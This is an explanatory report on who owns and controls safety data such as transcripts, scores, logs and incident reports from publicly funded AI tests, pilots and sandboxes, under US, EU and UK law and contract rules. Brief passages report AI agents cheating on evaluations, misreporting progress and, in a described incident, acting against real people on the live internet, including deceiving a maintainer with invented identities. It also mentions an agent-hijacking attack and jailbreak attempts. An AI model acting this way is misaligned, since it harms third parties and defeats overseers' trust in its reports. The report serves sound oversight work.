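# Who owns safety data from publicly funded AI testbeds and pilots

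## What safety data do public AI tests and pilots produce?

Public AI testing is work that governments do or fund to find out how AI systems behave. Government scientists measure models in laboratories, security specialists probe the most capable models for dangerous abilities, departments try out commercial AI assistants with their own staff, and regulators supervise companies that bring AI into fields such as medicine. Safety data are the records from this work that concern how a system fails or could do harm. Developers, agencies and safety researchers all have reasons to want them.

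The question of who owns these records has no simple answer, because the records vary widely and owning one involves several permissions that contracts usually give to different parties.

### Four settings

A testbed is a publicly funded facility or programme where people try out AI systems under controlled or realistic conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in summer 2026. Outside organisations submit models, and NIST runs them on data that the developers have never seen, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

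A government evaluation is a test of an AI model by or for a public body, before or after the model's release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a new name, but its assessment of a Chinese model released in June 2026 still uses the old one.

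In a procurement pilot, a public agency tries a commercial AI system for a limited time, under a contract or a free offer. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, for six months (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*).

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a company's trial of a new system, often with some rules relaxed. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, runs one called the AI Airlock, where its staff work with makers of AI medical devices. Its purpose, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, is to see how current regulation performs in practice.

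The balance of power between public bodies and companies varies by setting. NIST designs the AITE tests, but developers volunteer for them. CAISI also depends on developers for early access to a model. A department running a pilot is a customer, and much of the data it collects is about its own employees at work. In the Airlock, the regulator, MHRA, has authority over the companies, but they write part of the public record, since MHRA posted detailed case studies they had drafted alongside its *AI Airlock Programme Report* (2026).

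Pilots are also where safety data most often turn up by accident, since departments usually run them to find out whether a tool saves time. During a Copilot trial at the Department for Business and Trade, staff noticed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Observations like this are safety data even if the trial had another purpose.

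### Seven kinds of data

Test items are the questions, tasks and instructions that testers give a system. In a pilot of NIST's earlier programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe. In one exercise, testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plots of television series. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so NIST (2025) could publish its prompts and instructions without helping anyone cause harm. Agencies can rarely do the same with tests of real hacking skill. Developers who see test items can learn what the testers worry about. They can also train a model on the items, after which a high score means little. AITE therefore uses held-out test sets. An agency can use its items to check which risks it has covered and, if they don't leak, to test next year's models on the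 same questions. Outside researchers need the items to judge whether a test measures what the agency believes it measures.

A transcript is the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one session. For an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, it contains the instructions, the agent's running commentary, its calls to software tools and their results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, studied 6,390 transcripts in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. They came from agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises, an average of ten attempts per model at each exercise. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate doesn't distinguish either outcome from an inability to do the task.

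Transcripts can also expose the opposite error. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that staff used them to find and fix cases where models had cheated on an evaluation. An agency therefore needs transcripts to know whether it can trust its own scores. Developers can use them to trace a failure step by step and see where a safeguard failed. Researchers gain the most, because they can look for behaviour that nobody was scoring, such as an agent misreporting its progress.

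Scores are the numbers that summarise a test. NIST (2026) plans to show each model's name on AITE's public leaderboard, along with the data set, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. Developers can use scores to compare themselves with rivals, and an agency can use them to decide what to buy or what to worry about. An outsider can learn rather little from a score alone. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results and reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

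The ARIA pilot illustrates what gets lost. NIST published example risk scores for "Application C", a meal planner that scored 6.30 on a scale where 10 is the worst, without saying whose product it was. Such scores depend on human judgements. In one round, annotators considered 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 times they could not tell. Anyone who wants to check those 111 judgements needs the dialogues.

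System logs record technical details as a system runs, such as errors, tool calls, timings and blocked requests. Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* used this kind of telemetry. The trial distributed 2,500 licences for commercial tools across central government. The same agency ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services and now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer.

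That count can only include attempts that a person or system recognised. A researcher with the logs could search for successful attempts that went unnoticed. But the logs may also contain details of people's lives, since more than 10,000 people typed 26,000 questions into the assistant on topics including tax, benefits and visas. The agency can use the logs to assess reliability and misuse, while the developer can also use them as market research because they show how people use the product.

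An incident report describes an event in which a system caused harm or might have done so. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers one such event from a government evaluation. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Investigators then reviewed 122 runs of a hacking exercise and found that in 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

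Developers can use such a report to look for the same behaviour in their own tests. UK AISI learned that it had mistakenly left internet access open, built no monitoring to watch the runs live, and misconfigured some of the tasks so that the agents believed no legitimate solution existed. For researchers, the report is evidence that agents can deceive real people without anyone asking them to. Ten runs under unusual conditions cannot show how often this happens, as UK AISI also cautions.

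Records of fixes document what somebody changed after a test. CAISI found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, by combining ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The developer's engineers can use such records to learn which kinds of flaw recur, and the agency can use them to confirm that its warning had an effect. A researcher would want details of both the attack and the repair in order to try variants. Someone who has only the company's statement cannot check whether the repair was thorough.

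Much of what testers can record depends on special model versions, which are not themselves records. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and UK AISI ran its hacking exercise with the developers' misuse filters switched off. The agency can then measure what a model is able to do, rather than what its filters let through, and the developer gets an independent measurement of the same thing. An outside researcher could use such a version to tell whether a model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it, which is hard to do with the public product. Because a criminal could use it just as well, it has the weakest case for wide release of any item on the list. Findings from it also need a label, since they do not describe the product that customers use.

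### Five questions behind "ownership"

Several people make a transcript. A tester writes the prompts, a company's model generates the replies, outside software supplies some of the text, and an agency's assessors may add their judgements. Each can keep a copy without depriving the others of theirs. Copyright, contracts and funding rules all settle some part of the matter, which makes it more useful to ask about permissions one at a time:

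1. Who holds a copy?
2. Who may use it, and for what?
3. Who may publish it?
4. Who may stop others from publishing it?
5. Who may train models on it?

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, the contract between NIST and the organisations that submitted AI applications, sets different terms for nearly every type of data. When a test user talks to a company's chatbot, NIST's contractor collects the conversation, removes personal details and passes the anonymised version to NIST. The company may also record the conversation itself, so there can be three copies, which may differ.

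NIST may study the anonymised conversation and publish all of it at its own discretion. The company may publish only its chatbot's replies, and only after the research project ends; it may not share the user's messages. It cannot prevent NIST from publishing, even by leaving the programme, because NIST may keep using replies that the chatbot has already produced. The agreement has no clause on training models. NIST may share the logs with other participating companies for use in the project, and whether those companies could train a model on the logs would depend on the general wording about permitted use.

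Permission to publish also does not oblige an agency to publish. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* described a plan to release the anonymised dialogues after each series of tests. In June 2026 the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed planning documents, the agreement and a workshop recording, but no dialogues.

### What each party wants

Public money paid for much of this data, which is the clearest argument for letting the public see it. But the data also reveal details of a company's product, and sometimes a weakness that matters to national security.

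A developer wants to hear about flaws early and privately, and to know how its model compares with others. It does not want competitors to study its failures or attackers to reproduce them. Some of what testers see may be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An agency wants enough evidence to decide whether to buy a model, approve it or warn about it. It also wants developers to keep taking part, since CAISI's agreements are voluntary. It may want to keep some findings from foreign governments, and the agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments. Safety researchers want full transcripts, the settings used to produce them and the freedom to publish what they find, even if it embarrasses the developer or the agency.

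NIST acknowledged the clash in March 2026, when it announced work with OpenMined, a group that builds software for analysing data without receiving a copy of it. The stated aim was to meet both developers' security requirements and researchers' need for rigour.

The conflict is sharper for some kinds of data than for others. A transcript of a working attack is much less dangerous once the flaw is fixed, so the security case for withholding the ChatGPT Agent material weakened within days, though OpenAI's commercial interest in discretion may not have. Publishing scores mainly puts reputations at risk. AITE requires participants to accept publication under their own names, while NIST promises in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* to protect the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government label for material that is sensitive but not secret. This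 division seems sensible, but it is unclear whether leading developers will accept it, because the programme started in July 2026 with results from a single model.

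## Who owns test data in law, and how does the type of funding change the answer?

Nobody owns a test result as they would a physical object. If an AI agent fails 30 tasks out of 100, anyone who learns that fact lawfully and has not promised to keep it secret may repeat it. Control over test data comes from copyright, trade secret law, contracts, possession of the files and, in Europe, a database right. In the United States, most remaining questions about control depend on the type of agreement that funded the test. The same transcripts can be free for any use under one agreement and closed for 20 years under another.

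### What the general law protects

Copyright protects original expression but not facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. Much the same reasoning applies to a table of test scores.

A transcript is more complicated because copyright treats each contributor's part differently. A tester's prompt can qualify for copyright as original writing. The model's replies probably carry no copyright in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work must have a human author. In Britain, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it, which in a test could be the tester or the developer. If an agent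 copies web pages into its session, the owners of those pages keep their copyright, so an agency may have difficulty posting the full transcript even when the developer agrees.

Trade secret law usually gives a developer a stronger claim, but how much it covers depends on what the public can already see. A failure that any customer could find by typing into the public product is hard to call a secret, while the outputs of an unreleased model, or of a version without safeguards, could easily qualify. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

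The most useful court decision on this point is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned health and safety data on pesticides that Monsanto had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets in such data are property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. But Monsanto could claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It submitted later data knowing that the agency could disclose them. A government that intends to publish AI test data is therefore much less likely to owe compensation if it announces the terms before a company submits any data.

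Under the EU's 1996 Database Directive, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database also has a 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, while the United States has no equivalent. Investment in creating the data does not count, as the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about lists of horse races. The English Court of Appeal held in 2013 that people who record goals at live football matches are obtaining data. An AI test resembles both cases, since the tester stages the session and then records what the agent does in it, so it is unclear whether a court would say the tester creates the data or obtains them.

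Contracts can restrict uses of data that copyright allows, but they bind only the parties to them. Possession often matters more than any of these rights, because a developer that runs a test on its own servers controls access to the logs in practice, whoever has rights in them.

### Records that public employees write

In the United States, section 105 of the Copyright Act denies domestic copyright to any work that a federal employee prepares as part of official duties. Anyone there who obtains the prompts, annotations and reports that NIST's staff write may copy them. The government can still claim copyright abroad, and a separate statute lets NIST claim it at home for certain "standard reference data". For AI testing, it matters more that the rule does not cover what contractors write, since they do much of the work in programmes such as ARIA, and that it does not require agencies to release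 anything.

In Britain, by contrast, the Crown owns the copyright in works that its officers and servants make in the course of their duties, and the law treats the Crown as the maker of any database they compile. This includes reports by UK AISI's civil servants. In practice the difference is small for published material, because departments usually release it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. Crown copyright in unpublished material can last 125 years, though such records stay closed more because of secrecy than because of copyright.

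### Civilian contracts

Most US civilian agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. The FAR's standard data clause, 52.227-14, *Rights in Data-General* (2014), defines data as recorded information in any form, which includes transcripts, scores and logs. It excludes only records of contract administration, such as prices and management information.

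The government receives "unlimited rights" in "data first produced in the performance of this contract", which means it may use, disclose, copy, adapt and distribute the data "in any manner and for any purpose", and may let others do the same. An agency could post transcripts first produced under the contract on a public website without asking the contractor.

These rights are broad but not exclusive. The contractor may also use and publish any data that it first produced or specifically used in the work, unless federal law, the contract or a restrictive marking prevents it. It can claim copyright in scientific articles based on the data without permission, but needs the contracting officer's permission to claim it in other new data. The government keeps a permanent, free licence to reproduce the copyrighted material and distribute it to the public. For software, the licence does not include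 public distribution, which could matter if an AI agent writes programs during a test.

The freedom to use data includes training models on it, unless the contract prohibits that. This puts held-out test sets supplied by agencies at risk. A contractor must respect restrictive markings on data it receives for the job, but if the agency forgets to mark its test questions, they count as data the contractor "specifically used", and the contractor may publish them or train on them.

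Limited rights apply to trade secrets and confidential commercial information about things "developed at private expense". A company's confidential instructions to its model, written before the contract, would probably qualify. Under the basic clause, the company may withhold such material if it identifies what it is withholding and supplies a functional description instead. An optional paragraph lets the agency require delivery, but the agency may then disclose the data outside government only with the company's permission or for purposes listed in the contract. The rules give evaluation by people outside government as an example of such a purpose. An agency could use it to let independent safety researchers study confidential material, on condition that they do not reuse it or pass it on.

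A contractor cannot use the limited-rights exception to withhold data first produced under the contract. On this wording, records of an agent's failures during a government-funded test are new data, even if the agent itself is private property. Commercial sensitivity alone does not bring them under the exception, so a company that wants to withhold them would need to negotiate a separate exception in advance.

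Data that a contractor delivers without a restrictive notice count as unlimited-rights data. If the contractor left the notice off by accident and nobody has released the data, it normally has six months to ask permission to add the notice. An agency that doubts a notice must give the contractor 60 days to justify it before ignoring the notice.

If the contractor is a university, agencies may not restrict it from reporting the results of unclassified basic or applied research, except as federal statutes provide. With other contractors, agencies can restrict publication through their own supplementary rules. They can also designate some jobs as "special works", a category for data that a contractor compiles mainly for the government's own use. The clause for special works bars the contractor from releasing the data without written permission. A safety researcher choosing between a university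 and a consultancy therefore has a good reason to work through the university.

### What the rewrite of the purchasing rules changed

The US government has been rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) since 2025. The rewritten Part 27, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the central rule that the government acquires unlimited rights in data first produced under a contract. An archived copy from January 2009, *Subpart 27.4- Rights in Data and Copyrights*, has the same rule in nearly the same words. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's central purchasing, describes the changes to Part 27 as improvements in plain language and readability.

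Lawyers have found some minor substantive changes in the rewrite. Section 27.409(e) still directs officials to insert the special-works clause in contracts for data intended for the government's internal use. PilieroMazza, a law firm, reports that the rewrite deleted the instruction to use the clause, which is true of one other section.

The rewrite is also unfinished. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary departures from the codified regulation, and the council in charge of the FAR began replacing these with formal rules in June 2026. It proposed its version of Part 27 on 18 September, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a guide to the process by the law firm Wiley. Wiley's lawyers observe that this round of proposals goes further than the temporary text, though they don't single out data rights. For now, two contracts signed in the same year may have different wording,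 so each contract's own text governs.

### Defence contracts and small-business awards

The Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, uses its own data rules, which are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* replaced the text of those rules for contracting officers from 1 February 2026.

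Defence contract rules differ from civilian ones mainly in that they depend heavily on who paid to develop the product. They include an intermediate level called government purpose rights, which lets officials use data freely inside government but release them to outsiders only for activities in which the US government is a party. Commercial use is excluded. The definition covers transfers to foreign governments, so the defence department could give transcripts to UK AISI. It could also give them to a university helping with a government evaluation, but it could not publish them for unrestricted use.

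Under the familiar funding rule, the government has unlimited rights in the technical data if public money paid for all the development. If the company paid for all of it, the government has limited rights and must mostly keep the data inside government. If both paid, the government has government purpose rights, normally for five years, which then become unlimited rights.

The codified defence clause, DFARS 252.227-7013, gives the government unlimited rights in test data produced for a contract if the contract specified the test as part of the work, regardless of who paid for the product. A department that writes "run 1,000 sessions and record them" into a contract is therefore in a much stronger position than one whose contractor happens to run the same sessions while fixing bugs. The 2026 text applies these rules to non-commercial products, so a department that buys an ordinary commercial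 AI service will usually depend on the vendor's licence.

Small companies receive far more protection under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, in which agencies fund their research and agree to keep the resulting data confidential for a time. In defence contracts, this protection covers all technical data and software that the firm generates in the work. It starts when the department makes the award and lasts 20 years, unless the parties later agree on another period. A start-up that won an award in December 2026 to test AI agents could therefore have its transcripts protected until December 2046, long after people had stopped using those agents.

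The rules for civilian agencies are less consistent. The rewritten FAR still refers to a Small Business Administration (SBA) policy directive from 2002, and the older standard clause protects data for four years after the agency accepts the work. The SBA's 2019 directive raised the minimum to 20 years from the award. The protection has a reasonable purpose, since a small firm might not survive if an agency gave its research to a larger rival. But it treats evidence that a product is dangerous the same way as a clever design, and 20 years is hard to defend for safety data.

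### Grants

A grant supports work for a public purpose, whereas a contract buys something for the government. The government-wide rule on data from grants is section 200.315 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text in force in August 2026 appears under the title *Intangible property* in the eCFR, the government's continually updated online edition of its regulations.

Under this rule, title to intangible property "vests upon acquisition in the recipient or subrecipient". The recipient may claim copyright in works it develops. The government may "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use the data produced under a Federal award". It may also authorise others to do so, but only for federal purposes.

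The recipient owns the transcripts, but the government may publish them. The government's right to "obtain" the data is valuable because the standard contract clause includes no matching general right to collect it. But the permission for third parties is narrower than under a contract. An agency could clearly pass transcripts to a university that was evaluating models for it. Whether it could license them to a researcher with no link to any government project depends on how broadly one reads "federal purposes", which the section does not define.

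This limit matters much less in the United States once the agency publishes a transcript, because anyone can use the facts in it and copyright probably does not cover the model's replies. The agency's right to publish may therefore help outside researchers more than its right to authorise them.

The rule also gives outsiders a narrow way to request research data, discussed below. This route excludes trade secrets, commercial information, drafts and details that could identify study participants. Separately, federal agencies are supposed to help recipients give the public as much access as privacy and security allow, including restricted access where open release would be unwise. This is a recommendation, and an agency can do fairly little and still comply. The Defense Department applies the data provisions to its grants through award terms, according to the eCFR. It may omit the research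 data paragraph only from non-research awards that it expects to produce no research data.

Grant rules may change soon. The Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies and departments proposed a broad revision on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress then delayed it until 11 December in a stopgap funding law, according to NACo's *Congress passes short-term funding bill* (2026). Section 200.315 will be worth rechecking for any award drafted after that date.

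### CRADAs and other transactions

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner. NIST used CRADAs for the research consortium it set up around the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI.

The statute, section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, leaves most questions about data to negotiation but sets two rules on secrecy. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner, and the statute sets no end date for this duty. The laboratory may also protect information that the joint research produces, if it would have been a trade secret had the partner supplied it. This protection can last "up to 5 years after development" and covers freedom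 of information requests.

The five-year rule sets a maximum, and the laboratory "may" give protection but need not. An agency could agree to one year, or to no protection for evidence of serious hazards. The protection also covers only information that resembles a trade secret, so it would be hard to justify for a failure that anybody can reproduce with the public version of a model. However, a company has more bargaining power under a CRADA than under a contract, because it contributes its own resources and the laboratory may have no other way to see the model.

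Other transaction agreements allow even more freedom, because Congress lets certain agencies use them for research and prototypes outside the normal rules for contracts and grants. In June 2025, the Defense Department used one worth up to $200 million to fund prototypes from OpenAI. Neither the FAR clause nor its defence counterpart applies automatically, so the parties must write their own rules on data. A negotiator can copy the defence definitions, ask for full publication rights or settle for a summary. For research agreements under its main statute, the Defense Department can also withhold for five years certain technical information that companies submit in confidence.

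This flexibility could suit AI testing well, because the standard clauses predate transcripts and held-out test sets. But an agency that forgets to ask for data rights has no default to fall back on.

### Europe and Britain

Under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, the organisations that generate results own them. EU institutions may use the results without charge to develop and monitor policy, but not commercially.

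In return, participants must disseminate results as soon as feasible, deposit research data in a trusted repository and follow the principle that data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The basic US grant rule has no such requirement. The exceptions are wide, covering intellectual property, security and other legitimate interests, and a European participant makes the first judgement about whether its own commercial interests justify one. Data can also go unpublished under the US rule, because an agency that can publish a grantee's data may never obtain them.

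In Britain, too, the organisation that does the research usually owns what it produces. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, leaves intellectual property with the institution that generates it and expects researchers to share their data. By law, a contractor owns the copyright in work that a department commissions unless the contract transfers it. The Ministry of Defence's standard condition for research contracts, DEFCON 705, leaves results with the contractor and gives the ministry rights to use them. A British department therefore has to arrange by contract much of what a US civilian agency receives by default.

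### The same 1,000 transcripts under three agreements

Suppose a US civilian agency's staff write 100 tasks, and a company's AI agent attempts each one ten times. The company runs the sessions on its own servers and records 1,000 transcripts. Each transcript includes confidential instructions that the company wrote for the agent a year earlier at its own expense.

Under a contract with the standard FAR clause, the agency has unlimited rights in everything new in the transcripts. It may publish all 1,000 or give them to any researcher. The company may also publish them and train its next agent on them, unless the contract restricts this or the agency has marked its tasks. The company can cut the old instructions from the transcripts if it identifies the gap and describes what the instructions do.

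Now suppose the agency gives the company a grant and applies section 200.315, which agencies can do for companies as well as universities. The company has title to the transcripts. The agency may obtain and publish what the award produced, but can authorise others to use it only for federal purposes. The old instructions were not produced under the award, so the agency's right to obtain data probably does not cover them.

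Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the terms of the agreement largely determine who can use the test data and how long it stays confidential. If the agreement lets both sides use the results but grants the company the full period of protection, the laboratory may study the transcripts and withhold the commercially sensitive ones for five years. If the agent produced them on 1 March 2027, protection could last until 1 March 2032. The old instructions would stay confidential for as long as they remained a trade secret.

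| | Contract with the standard FAR clause | Grant under section 200.315 | CRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency's use** | Any purpose | Any use of data produced under the award | As agreed |
| **Agency's publication** | Allowed | Allowed | As agreed; the company's own secrets stay closed |
| **Company's use, including training** | Allowed unless the contract, the law or markings restrict it | Allowed unless award terms restrict it | As agreed |
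| **Company's publication** | Allowed, with the same exceptions | Allowed, with the same exception | As agreed |
| **Outside researchers' use, with the agency's permission** | Any purpose | Federal purposes | As agreed, once any protection ends |
| **What the company may withhold from the agency** | Its earlier secrets, and anything the agency has no contractual right to receive | Its earlier secrets, and new data until the agency asks for them | Whatever the agreement does not require it to share |
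| **What the agency may withhold from the public** | Its own copy, subject to freedom of information law | Its own copy, subject to the same law | Sensitive results for up to five years |

A contract would best suit an agency that wants to publish test data, while a company that wants to keep the data secret would prefer a CRADA, or an SBIR award if it is small enough to qualify. A grant is the best choice for an agency that did not know at the start which records it would need.

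### Rights to data that never arrive

All of this assumes that the agency has the transcripts. In the example, they are on the company's servers, and the contract might require only a 20-page report.

Under the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, clauses on data rights do not determine the type, amount or quality of data that a contractor must hand over, so the contract has to specify those separately. If the contract lists only the report, the company breaks no rule by keeping the 1,000 transcripts, and the agency cannot read them even though it has unlimited rights in them. Unlike a company withholding a trade secret, the company does not have to identify what it kept or offer a description in its place.

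Agencies can correct the omission through clause 52.227-16, on additional data requirements, which lets them order further data that the contractor first produced or specifically used in the work. They can order it during the contract and for three years after accepting the final deliverables, but must pay for converting, copying and delivering it. Officials should normally include the clause in contracts for experimental, research or demonstration work, unless they believe they already know all the data they will need. The clause also requires contractors to retain data for a period, although the contracting officer may release them from this duty to save storage costs. Without the clause, a company could delete its logs on its usual schedule before the agency asked for them.

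Another optional paragraph lets officials inspect, at the contractor's premises, data that the contractor has withheld as a trade secret or restricted software. They may do so only to check the claim of secrecy or to evaluate the contractor's work. This is a poor substitute for receiving the data, because officials get no copy for safety researchers to analyse.

Agencies have understandable reasons not to order all the data. Contractors charge for it, and storing sensitive transcripts creates a security risk. DoD policy is to acquire only the data and rights "necessary to satisfy agency needs", with a separate price for each item where practicable. An official with a fixed budget can easily decide that a report is enough. The needs of outside safety researchers do not clearly count as agency needs unless somebody writes them into the project's purpose.

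The public also has limited access to grant-funded data that the government never collects. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers sought the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had a right to obtain them but had never done so. Congress later created an exception for grants, now in section 200.315, but it applies only to data behind published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law. A typical AI test would not meet that condition, since its results usually inform a purchase, a warning or a conversation with the developer.

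The problem largely disappears when government staff run the test on government computers. UK AISI could investigate its July 2026 incident because it had the records. For tests on a company's systems, the list of deliverables can matter more than the phrase "unlimited rights".

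## Who controls the data when an agency buys or pilots a commercial AI system?

When a US agency buys a finished AI product, it usually accepts the vendor's standard licence in place of the default federal data rights. The product tends to run on computers the vendor controls, so the vendor can see the prompts, replies and errors. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, explains in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that commercial AI agreements typically let the provider keep data on how customers use the system and build what it learns into the product it sells to everyone.

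In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that overrides such terms. The clause is part of GSA's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Its main purpose is to protect government information, but it also affects who can use the evidence when an agency's AI assistant misbehaves.

### From the March draft to the final text

The parent guidance is M-25-22, an April 2025 memo to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires AI contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs and the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

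GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went well beyond that. It covered all contracts for AI capabilities and made the contractor answerable for any company whose model the contractor used. It also prohibited the AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier while using the supplier's model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate.

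GSA published a narrower draft, covering only large language models (LLMs), on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. It issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, which remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Officials could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Adding it to existing contracts is optional.

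The final clause applies when the government buys an AI product such as a chatbot, an agent or an AI-enabled office tool, and government data go into the model or come out of it. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It should therefore cover most pilots of AI assistants under new GSA contracts. If an agency arranges a pilot another way, such as by accepting a free offer on the vendor's terms, the agreement may not include the clause.

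### What counts as the government's data

Suppose an agency pilots an assistant that drafts replies to letters about benefits. An official uploads a letter and asks for a reply. The letter and the request are Data Inputs, a category that in the March draft covered prompts, documents, knowledge bases and the agency's standing instructions to the model. The assistant's reply is a Data Output, a category that also included logs, metadata and any action the system takes. Inputs and outputs together make up Government Data.

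Both drafts gave the government ownership of all this. The March draft also transferred to the government any intellectual property the vendor acquired in it. Copyright probably does not cover a model's replies, so this transfer matters less than the limits a vendor accepts by signing the clause.

Background Data belongs to the vendor. It covers proprietary content, reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract. The final clause excludes this material, and the proprietary data of third parties, from the definition of Data Outputs. If the assistant quotes a legal handbook that the vendor wrote years ago, the quoted passage still belongs to the vendor even though it appears in a government transcript. An agency that wants to publish the transcript might therefore have to cut the passage or ask permission.

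Technical records are the hardest to classify. The March draft excluded "technical system-level data" from Data Outputs, giving performance metrics, processing times and counts of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as examples. But the exclusion applied only if the records contained no government data and no "government usage context", a phrase that neither draft defined. Tillipman observed that the same type of record could therefore count as a Data Output or be excluded, and that the examples did not help anyone decide which.

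GSA responded with a definition close to one Tillipman had proposed. Government Usage Context now means a record, or a set of records taken together, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. The record or set must also reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. The final text separately excludes "technical system-level generated information" from Data Outputs.

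### Logs, refusals and safety filters

In both drafts, usage context brought a technical record back under the government's control. The new definition would have little purpose if GSA had dropped that link, so the sensible reading is that the exclusion still doesn't cover records with usage context. On that reading, the records most useful for safety research would divide roughly as follows.

| Record | Likely treatment | Reason |
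|---|---|---|
| Time the model took to answer one prompt | Vendor may keep and use it | It shows only how the system performed |
| Text of a refusal | Government Data | The model produced it in reply to an official |
| A safety filter's score for one blocked prompt, without the prompt | Vendor may probably keep and use it | Alone, it reveals little about the agency |
| Weekly count of blocked prompts at one agency, by topic | Probably Government Data | It suggests what staff are working on |
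| An agent's log of the files and databases it opened | Government Data | It reveals how the agency works |

If a record is left out of Data Outputs, the vendor may keep it, but the omission does not give anyone title to it. The clause's restrictions no longer apply, so control depends on who possesses the record and on the ordinary licence, both of which usually favour the vendor. The agency may have no right even to see the filter scores.

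A vendor therefore has to consider what its records reveal in combination. A thousand timestamped filter scores from one immigration office could show an unannounced surge in one type of case. Tillipman lists refusal patterns among the records that can expose an agency's priorities or gaps in its abilities. If such a pattern is usage context, the vendor cannot freely use it to tune a filter that blocks too much or too little.

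It is also unclear whose activities count. Records may reveal a lot about one small agency even if they reveal nothing about the federal government as a whole. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, which supports protecting each agency separately. Vendors could still reasonably argue about how significant an inference must be to be "material".

The vendor is the first to decide how data is classified, and it does so inside its own systems. Tillipman objected that the June draft did not require the vendor to record that it had classified anything, what rule it applied, or which records it left out. The government could ask for existing documents, but an official is unlikely to ask about a decision that nobody mentioned. A definition helps the vendor classify data better, but it doesn't let the government see what the vendor decided. One alternative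 is the approach of GSA's own AI platform, USAi, which separates types of system data and sets rules in advance for keeping and using each type.

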